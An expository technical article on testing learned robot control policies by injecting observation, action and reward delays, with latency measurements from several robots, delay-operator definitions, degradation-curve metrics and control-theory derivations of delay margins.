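# Latency and feedback-delay perturbations as a robustness test for learned control policies

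## Where delay enters a learned controller's loop

A feedback controller repeatedly measures the state of a system, computes a correction and applies it. A thermostat does this with the temperature of a room, and a robot does it with the positions of its joints and of the objects around it. The corrections depend on fresh measurements. A driver who steered by a picture of the road from half a second ago would keep turning after the car had straightened out, then have to turn back, and might end up weaving from side to side. In control theory, the *delay margin* is the largest added delay at which the loop is still stable, meaning that such weaving still dies out.

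In a learned controller, a *policy* computes the correction using a rule, today usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions. Each cycle of sensing, computing and acting is a *control step*, and its length is the *control period*, which is 100 ms for a policy that runs ten times a second. Engineers train most policies by reinforcement learning or imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network to raise the total reward over time. In imitation learning, the network learns to reproduce the actions that a demonstrator (a person or another policy) took in the same situations. Neither method guarantees that the finished policy tolerates *latency*, the time from a sensor measurement to the moment an action based on it takes effect.

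Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) measured the latency of a robot arm that assembles small parts, then increased it. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, they trained policies to insert a peg, screw a leg into a table top and fit a drawer into its box. A first policy learned by reinforcement in a simulator, with access to the exact position of every object. A second network then learned to produce the same actions from camera images, using 80,000 simulated runs of the first. This second network controls the real arm. It makes a small change to the gripper's target pose ten times a second, and a conventional controller turns the target into joint torques 500 times a second. The latency they measured arises in the slower outer loop, between the cameras and the target pose.

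### From the camera to the motor

Delay begins at the sensor. A camera has to collect light, read out its pixels and send the image to a computer, which takes about 30 ms on the assembly arm. Preparing the image for the network takes another 5 ms, and running the network once (inference) takes about 5 ms on a fast graphics card. The total is roughly 40 ms, three quarters of which passes before any processing begins.

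That figure leaves out the arm's own response. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, measured this last stage on a two-armed robot that folds garments, and found that the arm moved 15.3 ms after a command was published. Their policy is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions, and each run took 61.6 ms. They also tested the camera by filming a running time code on a screen. The camera's time stamp lagged the image by 17.7 ms, and the computer received the image 32.8 ms after the stamp, so measuring from the time stamp would miss about a third of the sensing delay. Yin and colleagues use cameras of the same make and do not say when their 30 ms begins, so the figure for the assembly arm may be somewhat higher.

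Running the policy on a computer outside the robot adds two more stages. A server can run a larger neural network than a robot can power and cool, but *Physical AI* (2026) notes that it also brings variable network and queueing times. Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026), in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving*, timed every stage on a miniature car that streams camera images over Wi-Fi to a desktop computer. Images queued for a median of 13 ms before inference, five times as long as inference took. Commands took a median of 3.4 ms to return to the car, but one in twenty took more than 65 ms.

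| Stage (ms) | Assembly arm, Yin and colleagues | Miniature car, Couto and colleagues (medians) | Garment-folding robot, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor to computer | about 30 | 27.4 | 17.7 + 32.8 |
| Processing and waiting | about 5 | 0.8 + 13.0 | no figure |
| Inference | about 5 | 2.5 | 61.6 |
| Command to robot | no figure | 3.4 | no figure |
| Robot's response | no figure | 7.4 (to the motor signal) | 15.3 |
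| Total | about 40 | 59.5 | 127 for the parts measured |

(The medians for the car do not add up to the median total, because slow stages do not all fall on the same image.)

A faster network reduces only the inference delay in this table. Wu and colleagues cut inference from 61.6 to 22 ms by reducing the number of refinement steps the model needs to generate its actions, but about 66 ms of delay from sensing and motion remained. The parts of an observation can also differ in age. On the garment-folding robot, joint readings reach the computer after 26.4 ms and images after about 50 ms, so the policy receives an image of the arm with joint angles measured slightly later.

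With a latency of 40 ms, the assembly arm completed the peg task in 85% of 41 attempts, the table leg in 56% of 55 and the drawer in 15% of 52, and Yin and colleagues describe its motion as smooth. They had not randomized latency during training, although their simulator did vary the motor delay by zero to two steps. When they artificially raised the inference latency to 60 ms, the arm jittered and performance, they write, "degrades substantially".

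The 60 ms is inference time alone, so it is not directly comparable to the 40 ms total. The paper gives no total for this condition, but if sensing and processing times were unchanged, it was about 95 ms, or nearly one full control step. The paper also reports no success rate at the higher setting and no settings in between, so performance may start to degrade anywhere between 40 and 95 ms, either gradually or abruptly.

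### Why simulation hides the delay

Most policies are trained, and often evaluated, in a simulator, where these delays need not exist. A typical simulation program advances its world by a fixed amount of time, pauses to extract an observation and run the policy, and then advances again. Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues (2018) write in *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot* that "the world stands still during computations". Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, call this arrangement turn-based, and it suits games like chess. Because the simulator waits for the policy, two policies that choose the same actions get the same score even if one takes five milliseconds to compute each action and the other takes five seconds.

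Chen, Zhang and Li (2026) report in *Reflex* that most simulation benchmarks for robot manipulation still pause the environment during inference. In the protocol of *Finding the Time to Think* (2026), by contrast, the environment advances one frame at fixed intervals, whether or not the policy has finished inference. It applies the action it has received by then, or a default if it has received none. Even this reveals little about the effect of delay if nothing in the scene moves, because a late action then only makes the task finish later. With moving targets, a delay of 100 ms can nearly halve the success rate, as Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *VLALagBench*.

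A policy that scores almost perfectly in simulation can do poorly on a real robot if the simulated latency is wrong. In *Robotic Table Tennis*, D'Ambrosio, Abelian and colleagues (2023) measured the latency of each component of their system. The ball's position reached the policy after 40 ms on average, and the arm took another 71 ms to carry out a command. They then trained policies in simulation at different multiples of the measured latencies and kept only those that earned more than 97.5% of the maximum reward there. On the real table, where a perfect score is 2.0, policies trained at the measured latency averaged 1.83. Those trained at half of it averaged 1.33, and those trained at zero did very poorly as a group, although one reached 1.54. Policies trained at one and a half times the measured latency also transferred badly, which suggests that the mismatch itself hurts transfer, not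 just too little delay in training.

### What a moving ball shows

An amateur's table tennis shot travels at up to 9 m/s, so the ball can move 36 cm in the 40 ms its position takes to reach the policy. This error is large but in principle correctable, since a ball in flight obeys known physics and a policy that receives its position and velocity can extrapolate. The robot's own paddle is harder to locate because its current position depends on commands the policy has issued since the measurement, which the measurement does not reflect.

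As an example, a paddle slides along a rail and can move 10 cm per control step. The ball will cross the rail at the 60 cm mark, and the paddle starts at 40 cm. At each step, the policy moves the paddle 10 cm towards the crossing point, or keeps it still if it is already there. Without delay, the paddle arrives in two steps and stays there.

Now suppose every command takes effect two steps late. The policy commands a move to the right, observes that the paddle is still at 40 cm, and commands a second move and then a third. When the paddle reaches 60 cm, the policy commands it to stay, but two earlier commands to move right have yet to take effect, and they carry the paddle to 80 cm. The corrections are also two steps late, so the paddle swings back to 40 cm and keeps moving between these two positions for as long as the rule applies. If the ball arrives after six steps, the paddle is 20 cm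 past it.

The rule fails because the same observation can now occur in situations that call for different actions. If the paddle is observed at 40 cm and the ball is due at 60 cm, the paddle needs another move command if none are outstanding, but not if two steps to the right are already under way. A policy that receives only the latest observation must respond identically in both situations.

The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning rules this situation out by assumption. It models the world as a *Markov decision process*, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the current action. This is the *Markov property*, and it is what entitles a policy to ignore the past. Write $s_t$ for the state at control step $t$, $o_t$ for the observation and $a_t$ for the action that the policy chooses. In the notation of a survey by Alves Neto (2026), *Reinforcement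 Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, an *observation delay* of $\tau_o$ steps means that the policy receives

$$o_t = s_{t-\tau_o},$$

and an *action delay* of $\tau_a$ steps means that the world moves according to

$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid s_t,\, a_{t-\tau_a}).$$

With an action delay of $\tau_a$ steps, an action chosen at step $t$ first affects state $s_{t+\tau_a}$. Predicting that state from the newest observation, which is $\tau_o$ steps old, requires the last $\tau_o + \tau_a$ actions, from $a_{t-\tau_o-\tau_a}$ to $a_{t-1}$. The two delays add up, so for choosing the next action it makes no difference whether the lag is in the camera or the motor. Ramstedt and Pal analyze a one-step delay, in which the policy has exactly one control step to compute. The state $s_t$ is then enough to predict the future only when combined with the pending action, which is why some designers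 add past actions to the policy's input.

The assembly arm came close to that single-step case. At a latency of 40 ms, the arm follows the previous target for 40 ms after each image, which is less than half a control step. At 95 ms, it follows the previous target for almost the whole step. The loss of the Markov property is a plausible cause of the jitter, but this is not established, because the camera policy receives its five most recent observations and could partly infer the arm's motion from them.

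Researchers also study *reward delay*, in which the learning signal for an action arrives some steps later. This makes learning harder but does not affect a policy that has finished training.

### The question behind the test

A delay test adds latency to a trained policy's control loop in controlled amounts, holds everything else fixed, and plots performance against latency as a *degradation curve*. The aim is to learn about the loop from how fast performance falls as delay increases.

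Two of the robots above have been tested in this way, with very different results. Couto and colleagues fed delayed images to the miniature car's policy in a simulation of the car and track. With no delay, the car strayed 2.2 cm from its route on average. The error grew gradually with delay, to 11 or 12 cm on the worst of four routes, but the car never left its course, even at 300 ms. D'Ambrosio and colleagues delayed the ball observations of three good policies on the real table tennis robot. Performance stayed level at moderate latencies but dropped sharply at 150 ms, with most balls going into the net.

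The car's apparent robustness to delay reflects its speed as much as its policy, since at 0.15 m/s it covers less than 5 cm in 300 ms. The table tennis robot, by contrast, has a deadline, because a ball at amateur speed crosses the table in 0.4 seconds. D'Ambrosio and colleagues think the robot probably ran out of time to react and swung too late. A robot can miss a deadline like this even when its feedback loop is far from unstable.

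## How delay is injected and what is recorded

An experimenter delays a control loop by inserting software between the policy and the robot or simulator. The software holds each signal in a buffer and releases it late. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines several of these delay operators exactly, as part of a software library that trains policies in simulation and then disturbs their sensors, motors, physics or timing. Implementation details, such as what the buffer contains before the first signal arrives, can change the result of a test.

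### The delay operators

Under an observation delay $\delta_o$, the library keeps a history $\mathcal{H}_t$ of time-stamped observations and gives the policy

$$\tilde{o}_t = \mathcal{I}(\mathcal{H}_t,\; t-\delta_o),$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ interpolates linearly between neighboring entries. Suppose a joint stands at 10° at 100 ms and at 14° at 120 ms. With a delay of 30 ms, the policy receives the value for 110 ms, which is 12°, at 140 ms. Early in an episode, when the history does not reach back far enough, the policy receives the very first observation.

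Interpolation matters when the delay is shorter than a control step. Chen and colleagues test observation delays of 2 to 4 ms on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with a control step of 8 ms. Rounding to whole steps would turn most of these delays into zero. Interpolation works for numbers such as joint angles, but blending two camera images would produce a double exposure that no camera records, so a test on images has to use whole frames.

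For an action delay of $\delta_a$ steps, a queue holds back the policy's commands. If the policy chooses $a_t$ at step $t$, the robot carries out

$$\tilde{a}_t = a_{\max(t-\delta_a,\,0)}.$$

With a delay of two steps, the robot carries out $a_0, a_0, a_0, a_1, a_2$ and so on. The first command takes effect at once and runs three times because the queue holds nothing older. Another common choice is to fill the queue with a neutral command, such as "stay".

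The difference can be seen in the run where the paddle moves along its rail toward the crossing point at 60 cm, with a delay of two steps. The queue originally started with two "stay" commands. The right half of the table shows the same run with the queue starting with copies of the first command instead.

| Step | Position, "stay" first (cm) | Command | Carried out | Position, copies first (cm) | Command | Carried out |
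|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | right | stay | 40 | right | right |
| 1 | 40 | right | stay | 50 | right | right |
| 2 | 40 | right | right | 60 | stay | right |
| 3 | 50 | right | right | 70 | left | right |
| 4 | 60 | stay | right | 80 | left | stay |
| 5 | 70 | left | right | 80 | left | left |
| 6 | 80 | | | 70 | | |

With the same policy and the same nominal delay, the paddle misses a ball that arrives at step 6 by 20 cm in one case and by 10 cm in the other. Two steps can change the outcome of a short episode, though they hardly matter in a walking episode of a thousand steps.

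The library can apply a reward delay of $k$ steps in two ways. It can deliver each reward $k$ steps late, so that $\tilde{r}_t = r_{t-k}$, or it can collect rewards and deliver their sum every $k$ steps. With $k=4$, the second method turns rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 0, 0, 0 and 10. Both methods deliver any pending reward when the episode ends, so the total stays the same.

Neither version of reward delay can degrade a frozen policy, because the policy does not take rewards as input and its weights are no longer updated. Chen and colleagues therefore apply reward delays of 4 to 64 steps only during training and test the resulting policies without delay.

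A slow computer can also stretch the control period. The library adds a random extra time $\xi_t$ to the normal period $\Delta t_0$, and the simulator, which advances in small substeps of length $h$, holds the current command for

$$\kappa_t = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{\Delta t_0 + \xi_t}{h}\right)$$

substeps. With a normal period of 20 ms, a substep of 2 ms and an extra 7.2 ms, one command lasts 14 substeps instead of 10. The command is fresh when it begins, but it runs too long and the next observation comes late. The library draws $\xi_t$ anew at every decision, so this operator also produces jitter, the variation of latency from one step to the next.

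### From milliseconds to steps

A delay of $\delta$ milliseconds is $\delta/T$ control steps, where $T$ is the control period in milliseconds. The period is 50 ms for a policy that runs at 20 Hz and 20 ms for one that runs at 50 Hz.

| Delay | Steps at 20 Hz | Steps at 50 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 0.4 | 1 |
| 50 ms | 1 | 2.5 |
| 100 ms | 2 | 5 |
| 250 ms | 5 | 12.5 |

A queue can hold only whole steps, so an experimenter has to round the fractions in this table up or down. At 20 Hz, a latency of 70 ms becomes either 50 or 100 ms. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) converts the measured inference times of two VLA models into one to five steps of 50 ms, and at that resolution rounding alone can shift the delay by tens of milliseconds.

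A delay counted in steps is also hard to interpret without the duration of a step. One step is 8 ms on the simulated Hopper and 67 ms in the Atari games used in *At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018), a study of agents with human-like reaction times. Those agents acted only on every second, third or fourth frame, depending on the experiment, and the paper notes that this adds further delay. An agent that acts on every $f$-th frame reacts on average $(f-1)/2$ frames later than the delay set by its queue.

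### When a late observation equals a late action

With an action delay of $k$ steps, the policy chooses at step $t-k$ the action that takes effect at step $t$. It has seen observations up to $o_{t-k}$, and it can remember the commands still in the queue, up to $a_{t-1}$. With an observation delay of $k$ steps, it chooses that action at step $t$ itself, but its newest observation is again $o_{t-k}$, and it again remembers its actions up to $a_{t-1}$. In both cases it decides on the basis of

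$$h_t = (o_0,\dots,o_{t-k},\; a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

*Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sintes, Bušić and Zhu, 2026) proves that a policy based on this history produces the same distribution of trajectories under either delay. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht showed a narrower version in 2003, for a single agent and an unlimited time horizon.

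The proof requires the first $k$ actions to use the same information in both cases, which Sintes and colleagues call arguably their strongest assumption. The operators in *RobustRLlib* satisfy this assumption when the policy $\pi$ is deterministic and uses only the newest observation. With either delay, the robot then executes $\pi(o_{\max(t-k,0)})$, and the paddle behaves as shown in the right half of the table. If the policy adds random noise to its actions, the two delays are no longer equivalent, because the action queue repeats one random draw while the observation delay leads to a new draw at each step.

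An action delay can reproduce an observation delay only if all parts of the observation are equally late. Delaying a robot's camera but not its joint sensors is a legitimate and realistic test, but no action delay reproduces it.

Action and observation delays give the learner different rewards even when the behavior is the same. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) note in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* that under an action delay of $n$ steps, the learner receives $r(s_t, a_{t-n})$ at step $t$, the reward for the current state and the old command now acting on it. Under an observation delay, it receives $r(s_{t-n}, a_t)$, the reward for an old state and the newest action.

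Malmir, Josifovski and colleagues (2023), in *DiAReL*, point out that observation delay and action delay are equivalent for a learner only if the reward is as late as the observation. A simulator can supply the reward immediately. When they trained a two-jointed robot arm to reach and hold a target under random delays of up to about 0.3 seconds, immediate rewards led to higher returns. Sintes and colleagues also found that learning with standard algorithms was harder under action delay than under observation delay, although the best possible policies are the same. For a finished policy, the reward is only a score, so an experimenter can avoid this problem by computing it from the true state and the action carried out.

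### Freezing a policy or training it again

Write $J(\pi, d)$ for the average return of policy $\pi$ under delay $d$, and $\pi_d$ for the policy that results from training under delay $d$. An experimenter can then plot either of two curves:

$$F(d) = J(\pi_0, d) \qquad\text{or}\qquad L(d) = J(\pi_d, d).$$

The frozen curve $F$ follows one finished policy as the delay grows, so it measures robustness. The retrained curve $L$ uses a new policy at each delay, so it measures how well an algorithm can learn the task with that delay. Both curves start at the same value and usually fall, so a reader who sees only the plot can easily confuse them.

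*Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that a longer delay lowers the highest return any policy can reach. Even a perfect learning algorithm, retraining the policy at each delay, would therefore get lower returns as the delay grows. Such a decline does not show that any policy is fragile. A frozen policy has this unavoidable loss too, and it usually loses more return because it acts as if there were no delay.

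*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) proposes adding delays to existing simulated tasks and judging a policy's robustness by the correlation between the size of the delay and the policy's total reward. Its example is a simulated humanoid whose commands pass through a queue of $n$ steps.

In the Real-World RL suite, a benchmark that followed a year later, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues instead trained two leading algorithms of the time, D4PG and DMPO, separately under each delay. The tasks were to swing up a pole on a cart and to make a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid figure walk. Delays ranged from 0 to 20 steps for actions and observations and from 0 to 100 steps for rewards. Each run lasted 30,000 episodes, with five random seeds, and the reported score is the average over the last 100 training episodes.

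Performance fell as the delays grew, with similar curves for action and observation delay. Reward delay did much less harm, and in most tasks scores did not drop significantly until it approached 100 steps. The suggested reason is that an algorithm can still credit a late reward to the action that earned it, although this failed at shorter delays for the humanoid. These results concern learning under delay and do not show whether a policy trained without delay could tolerate even one step of it.

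*At Human Speed* had already used the retrained design in 2018. Firoiu and colleagues trained agents on six Atari games with action delays of 0 to 5 steps (up to 333 ms) and on the fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Melee* with delays of up to 250 ms. Scores fell markedly as delay increased in *Melee* and in every Atari game except *Ms. Pac-Man*, where results were mixed.

The agents also received the contents of the action queue as an input. In principle, this removes the ambiguity that caused the paddle to fail, since *Delay-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2020) proves that a task with a $d$-step action delay is equivalent to an undelayed task whose state includes the queue. But the enlarged task is harder to learn because it has $|A|^d$ times as many states, where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions.

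Firoiu and colleagues gave their *Melee* agents a neural network that predicts the game's state when the new action will take effect. With a delay of 200 ms, an agent with this network won three of eight games against a professional player after three days of training, while an agent without it lost all six of its games after seven days. The performance of a policy retrained under delay therefore depends on the learning method as well as on the delay.

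Chen and colleagues use the frozen design for most of their tests. They train five policies per method with different random seeds, freeze them, and run each for 20 episodes per condition. A frozen policy may still have been trained with delays. For a humanoid robot, the researchers train some policies with action delays of 20 to 60 ms and test them at 80 ms, which shows how far robustness extends beyond the training range.

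### What the robot does in the meantime

When an action is delayed, the robot still has to do something until it arrives. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a default behavior to the Markov decision process to specify what the system does between the policy's actions. For example, the robot may stand still or keep carrying out earlier commands.

Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *HOMEWARD* how much depends on this choice. Their software helps a frozen VLA policy cope with a moved camera by redrawing each image as if from the original position. Redrawing takes about 0.21 seconds, but their simulator pauses during computation, so they added a delay of 0.25 seconds (five steps at 20 Hz) in two ways. In one, the robot held its pose for five steps after each image while the rest of the scene kept moving. In the other, the robot never stopped, and the policy received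 images and joint positions from five steps earlier.

When the robot paused during the delay, the success rate with HOMEWARD changed by between −3.7 and +1.2 percentage points on two sets of manipulation tasks. Acting on old observations lowered the same policies' success rates by 38 to 70 points with HOMEWARD and by 15 to 48 points without it. With HOMEWARD, the model π0 completed 78.3% of the longer tasks without delay, 77.3% when it paused and 26.5% when it acted on old observations. These policies plan several actions at a time, and Lyu and colleagues explain that when a policy plans from a position the robot has already left, the plan repeats motion the robot has already carried out.

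Holding still appears to hurt performance very little, partly because the pauses did not count against the time limit. A policy that carries out eight actions per image and then waits for five steps takes over 60% longer to make the same movement, and a moving target would have kept moving during the pauses. *Same Path, Less Time* counts the waiting time and includes tasks with moving targets.

### Measures of the curve

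The simplest summary of a degradation curve is *retention*, the performance at a given delay divided by the performance at zero added delay:

$$\rho(d) = \frac{J(d)}{J(0)}.$$

Retention and the raw drop in success rate can rank policies in opposite orders. When π0 acted on old observations in the longer tasks, it retained 34% of its performance with HOMEWARD and 30% without it. Its success rate fell further with HOMEWARD, by 52 points against 32, because it started much higher.

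The ratio needs a meaningful zero. In a pushing task in *RobustRLlib*, rewards are negative, and a good policy scores about −24 while random actions score about −146. If delay lowered the good policy's score to −60, dividing −60 by −24 would give a retention of 250%. Chen and colleagues avoid this by placing each average return $\bar{R}$ on a scale between two fixed reference scores:

$$S = 100\,\frac{\bar{R}-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}.$$

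With the random and the good score as references, −60 becomes about 70 out of 100, and retention is about 70%.

The *slope* is the change in performance per millisecond between two delays. It can vary greatly along one curve, as in this invented example of two policies' success rates:

| Added delay | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 90% | 90% |
| 50 ms | 88% | 89% |
| 100 ms | 80% | 88% |
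| 150 ms | 32% | 87% |

Policy A loses 0.04 points per millisecond over the first 50 ms and almost a full point per millisecond over the last 50. The correlation that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues proposed in 2019 would be misleading here if taken literally. It is −0.86 for policy A and −1 for policy B, which makes policy B look more sensitive to delay even though it barely declines. This happens because a correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, not how steep the line is. They also suggest averaging performance over all the disturbed conditions. The averages, about 67% and 88%, rank the two policies correctly but don't show policy A's sudden drop.

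A *threshold delay* locates the drop. It is the smallest delay at which retention falls below a chosen level $c$:

$$d_c = \min\{d : \rho(d) < c\}.$$

For $c = 80\%$, policy A crosses the threshold when its success rate falls to 72%. Linear interpolation between the last two points gives a delay of 108 ms at the crossing, but the measurements show only that it lies between 100 and 150 ms. The experimenter has to choose $c$ before seeing the results, because almost any policy could be made to look robust by picking $c$ afterward.

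### What a report has to state

A curve from one laboratory is comparable with a curve from another only if both reports give the conditions that shape it:

- The latency already in the loop. "Zero added delay" may mean 0 ms in a simulator and 40 ms or more on a real robot. Chen and colleagues took the execution delay of one real robot from its logs, 83 ms, and placed their simulated delays on both sides of it.
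- Which signals arrive late, how the experimenter rounds the delay to steps, what the queue first contains and what the robot does while it waits. The control period belongs here too, along with any delay that the policy met in training.
- The number of training seeds and test episodes. With 20 independent episodes, a true success rate of 80% has a standard error of 9 points, so a drop of that size between two delays may be chance. Starting each episode from the same situation at every delay reduces this noise.
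- Results for each task. When *Right Goal, Wrong Body* (2026) tested π0.5, a frozen VLA model, on eight simulated tasks, success at one latency setting ranged from 23% to 91%. At a longer one, it fell to zero in three tasks but was still 66% in another.
- The speed of the robot and its target, which determines how far each moves during the delay.
- Any deadline, such as the arrival of a ball or a simulator's limit on the number of steps, and whether waiting counts towards it.

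## The largest delay a stable loop can tolerate

A delay test measures the delay at which a loop fails. For simple loops, an engineer can calculate that delay in advance from how fast the loop reacts and how much lag it can absorb at that speed.

### Why late corrections cause oscillation

Suppose a robot hand is $x$ centimeters to the right of its target, and a controller moves it back at a speed of $kx$. With $k = 10$ per second, a hand that is 2 cm away moves at 20 cm/s. Without delay, the hand slows down as it approaches and never overshoots. With a delay of $T$, its velocity $x'$ depends on where it was a time $T$ ago:

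$$x'(t) = -k\,x(t-T).$$

With a long enough delay, the hand overshoots the target, like the paddle on its rail, because the hand stops only when the measurement shows it at the target, a time $T$ after it passed.

The limit of stability is a swing that neither grows nor shrinks. In such a swing, the hand takes a quarter of a cycle to get from the target to the turning point, and this takes a time $T$, so a full cycle lasts $4T$. Measured in radians per second, with $2\pi$ radians to a cycle, the frequency is $\omega = 2\pi/4T = \pi/2T$. A sinusoidal swing of size $A$ has a top speed of $A\omega$, while the controller commands a top speed of $kA$. The two agree only if $\omega = k$, which means

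$$kT = \frac{\pi}{2} \approx 1.57.$$

The swings die out if the delay is shorter than this and grow if it is longer. *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (Ohira and Ohira, 2022) lists these results for the same equation and adds that the approach is free of overshoot only up to $kT = 1/e \approx 0.37$. For $k = 10$, the hand starts to overshoot at a delay of 37 ms and becomes unstable at 157 ms. A task that penalizes overshoot can therefore fail at less than a quarter of the delay margin.

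### From phase margin to delay margin

The same reasoning works for other loops if they are linear (doubling the input doubles the response) and their behavior does not change over time. If we cut such a loop at one point and feed a sinusoid into one end, it passes through the controller and the *plant* (the system under control) and comes out the other end with the same frequency but a different amplitude and some lag. The *loop gain* is the output amplitude divided by the input amplitude.

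A feedback controller subtracts the signal that returns around the loop. If that signal is a wave that lags by half a cycle, or 180°, subtracting it is the same as adding the original wave, so the correction reinforces the error. If the loop gain is also exactly 1 at that frequency, the wave keeps the same amplitude on every trip around the loop and the oscillation never dies out.

Engineers use two margins to measure how far a loop is from this condition. The *crossover frequency*, $\omega_c$, is the frequency at which the loop gain is 1, and it indicates roughly how fast the loop reacts. The *phase margin*, $\varphi$, is the extra lag at that frequency that would bring the total to 180°. The *gain margin* is the factor by which the loop gain can change before it reaches 1 at the frequency where the lag is 180°.

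A delay affects only the lag. A sinusoid that arrives a time $T$ late is

$$\sin(\omega(t-T)) = \sin(\omega t - \omega T),$$

which has the same size as before and a phase shifted by $\omega T$. Frazzoli (2010), in *Recitation 11*, gives the example of a wave with a period of 10 seconds. A delay of 2.5 seconds shifts it by a quarter of a cycle, or 90°. The same delay would shift a wave with a period of 5 seconds by 180°, so fast oscillations suffer more.

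Since the delay leaves the size of the wave alone, the crossover frequency stays where it was, and the phase margin shrinks from $\varphi$ to $\varphi - \omega_c T$. It reaches zero when

$$T_{\max} = \frac{\varphi}{\omega_c},$$

with $\varphi$ in radians (180° is $\pi$ radians). This is the delay margin. For the robot hand, the loop gain is $k/\omega$ and the lag is 90° at every frequency, because position is the accumulated effect of velocity. The crossover frequency is therefore $k$, the phase margin is $\pi/2$, and the formula gives $\pi/2k$ as before.

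The delay margin is the phase margin divided by the crossover frequency, so a loop with a large phase margin can still have a small delay margin if its crossover frequency is high. In an exercise in *Delay and delay margin*, a loop with a phase margin of 100° crosses over at 0.5 radians per second, which gives a delay margin of 3.49 seconds. Raising the controller's gain tenfold moves the crossover to 5 radians per second and cuts the delay margin to 0.296 seconds, although the phase margin is still very large at 85°.

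The formula also assumes exactly one crossover. If the loop gain stays below 1 at all frequencies, no delay can make a stable loop unstable. With several crossovers, the delay margin is the smallest ratio of phase margin to crossover frequency, but a delay longer than this margin can make the loop stable again. *Impact of Communication Delay and Sampling on Small-Signal Stability* (Ghimire, Venkatasubramanian and Torresan, 2025) shows this for a lightly damped oscillator with two crossovers, which is stable with a delay of 0.1 seconds, unstable at 0.2 and stable again at 1 second. Applying the formula to both crossovers puts the unstable range between about 0.14 and 0.83 seconds. A test that tried only delays of 0.1 and 1 second would miss this range.

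### A plant that runs away

The robot hand stays put if the controller does nothing. Many robots are less forgiving, because a small lean grows into a larger one. The simplest model of such a plant adds a term that makes the error grow:

$$x'(t) = a\,x(t) - k\,x(t-T).$$

With $a = 2$ per second, an uncorrected error doubles about every 0.35 seconds. The controller has to correct the error faster than it grows, so $k$ must be larger than $a$.

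To find the delay margin, suppose again that the loop is exactly at the limit and oscillates steadily as $x = \cos \omega t$. Then $x' = -\omega \sin \omega t$, and the delayed term expands to

$$k\cos(\omega t - \omega T) = k\cos\omega T\,\cos\omega t + k\sin\omega T\,\sin\omega t.$$

Both sides of the equation agree at all times only if the cosine terms match and the sine terms match:

$$a = k\cos\omega T, \qquad \omega = k\sin\omega T.$$

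Squaring and adding these gives $a^2 + \omega^2 = k^2$, so the frequency is $\omega = \sqrt{k^2-a^2}$. The first equation gives the phase shift, $\omega T = \arccos(a/k)$. Together,

$$T_{\max} = \frac{\arccos(a/k)}{\sqrt{k^2-a^2}}.$$

The numerator is the phase margin and the denominator is the crossover frequency. *Stability region and critical delay* (Nishiguchi, 2021) proves that the loop is stable at every delay below this value and unstable at every delay above it. When $a = 0$, the formula reduces to $\pi/2k$, the result for the robot hand.

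For $a = 2$ per second, four choices of $k$ give the following loops. The recovery time, $1/(k-a)$, is how long the loop without delay takes to reduce an error by 63%.

| $k$ (per second) | Recovery time | Phase margin | Crossover (rad/s) | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 s | 37° | 1.5 | 429 ms |
| 4 | 500 ms | 60° | 3.5 | 302 ms |
| 10 | 125 ms | 78° | 9.8 | 140 ms |
| 20 | 56 ms | 84° | 19.9 | 74 ms |

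The most aggressive controller recovers nine times as fast as the one with $k = 4$ and has a larger phase margin, but it tolerates only a quarter as much delay. This weakness would not show in tests without delay, where the controller corrects errors quickly and without overshoot. A learning algorithm that rewards fast correction in a simulator without delay would therefore tend to favor it.

The most cautious controller in the table would become unstable even without delay if its push weakened by more than 20%, for example because of a low battery, since $k$ would then fall below 2.

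A plant that settles by itself has a negative $a$. In Frazzoli's example, $a = -1$, and without delay the loop is stable however large $k$ is. With a delay of 1 second, it is stable only for $k$ below 2.26. If $k$ is 1 or less, no delay makes the loop unstable, because the controller's action is too weak to outweigh the plant's own tendency to settle.

Lowering the gain lets a loop tolerate more delay. Frazzoli also suggests adding phase at the crossover frequency, which a controller can do by responding to the error's rate of change as well as its size. If the delay is known, the controller can also predict what the plant will do during that time, as the Smith predictor does.

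### A limit that no redesign removes

In the runaway example, the delay margin gets closer and closer to $1/a$, or 500 ms, as $k$ falls toward $a$. That is the most a controller can achieve if it only multiplies the latest measurement by a number. A controller with memory can do better, but not without limit. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, proved that if a plant has an error that grows at a rate $p$, no linear time-invariant (LTI) controller has a delay margin above

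$$\frac{2}{p}.$$

For the plant with $a = 2$, this is 1 second. "Time-invariant" means that the controller applies the same rule at all times.

Their proof replaces the delay with a simpler element that also shifts the phase of a sinusoid without changing its amplitude. At one setting, this element cancels the plant's growing error out of the signal around the loop, so no controller can stabilize the plant. As the element's setting increases gradually from no effect to that point, the loop must reach the limit of stability on the way and oscillate at some frequency. A plain delay no longer than $2/p$ can produce the same phase shift at that frequency.

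If the plant has only one growing error and never responds in the wrong direction at first, controllers can come as close to the limit as desired. Middleton and Miller construct such a controller but warn that it may have poor gain and phase margins and is not meant for practical use. An engineer can therefore use $2/p$ to rule out delays that are too long, but not to show that a shorter delay is safe.

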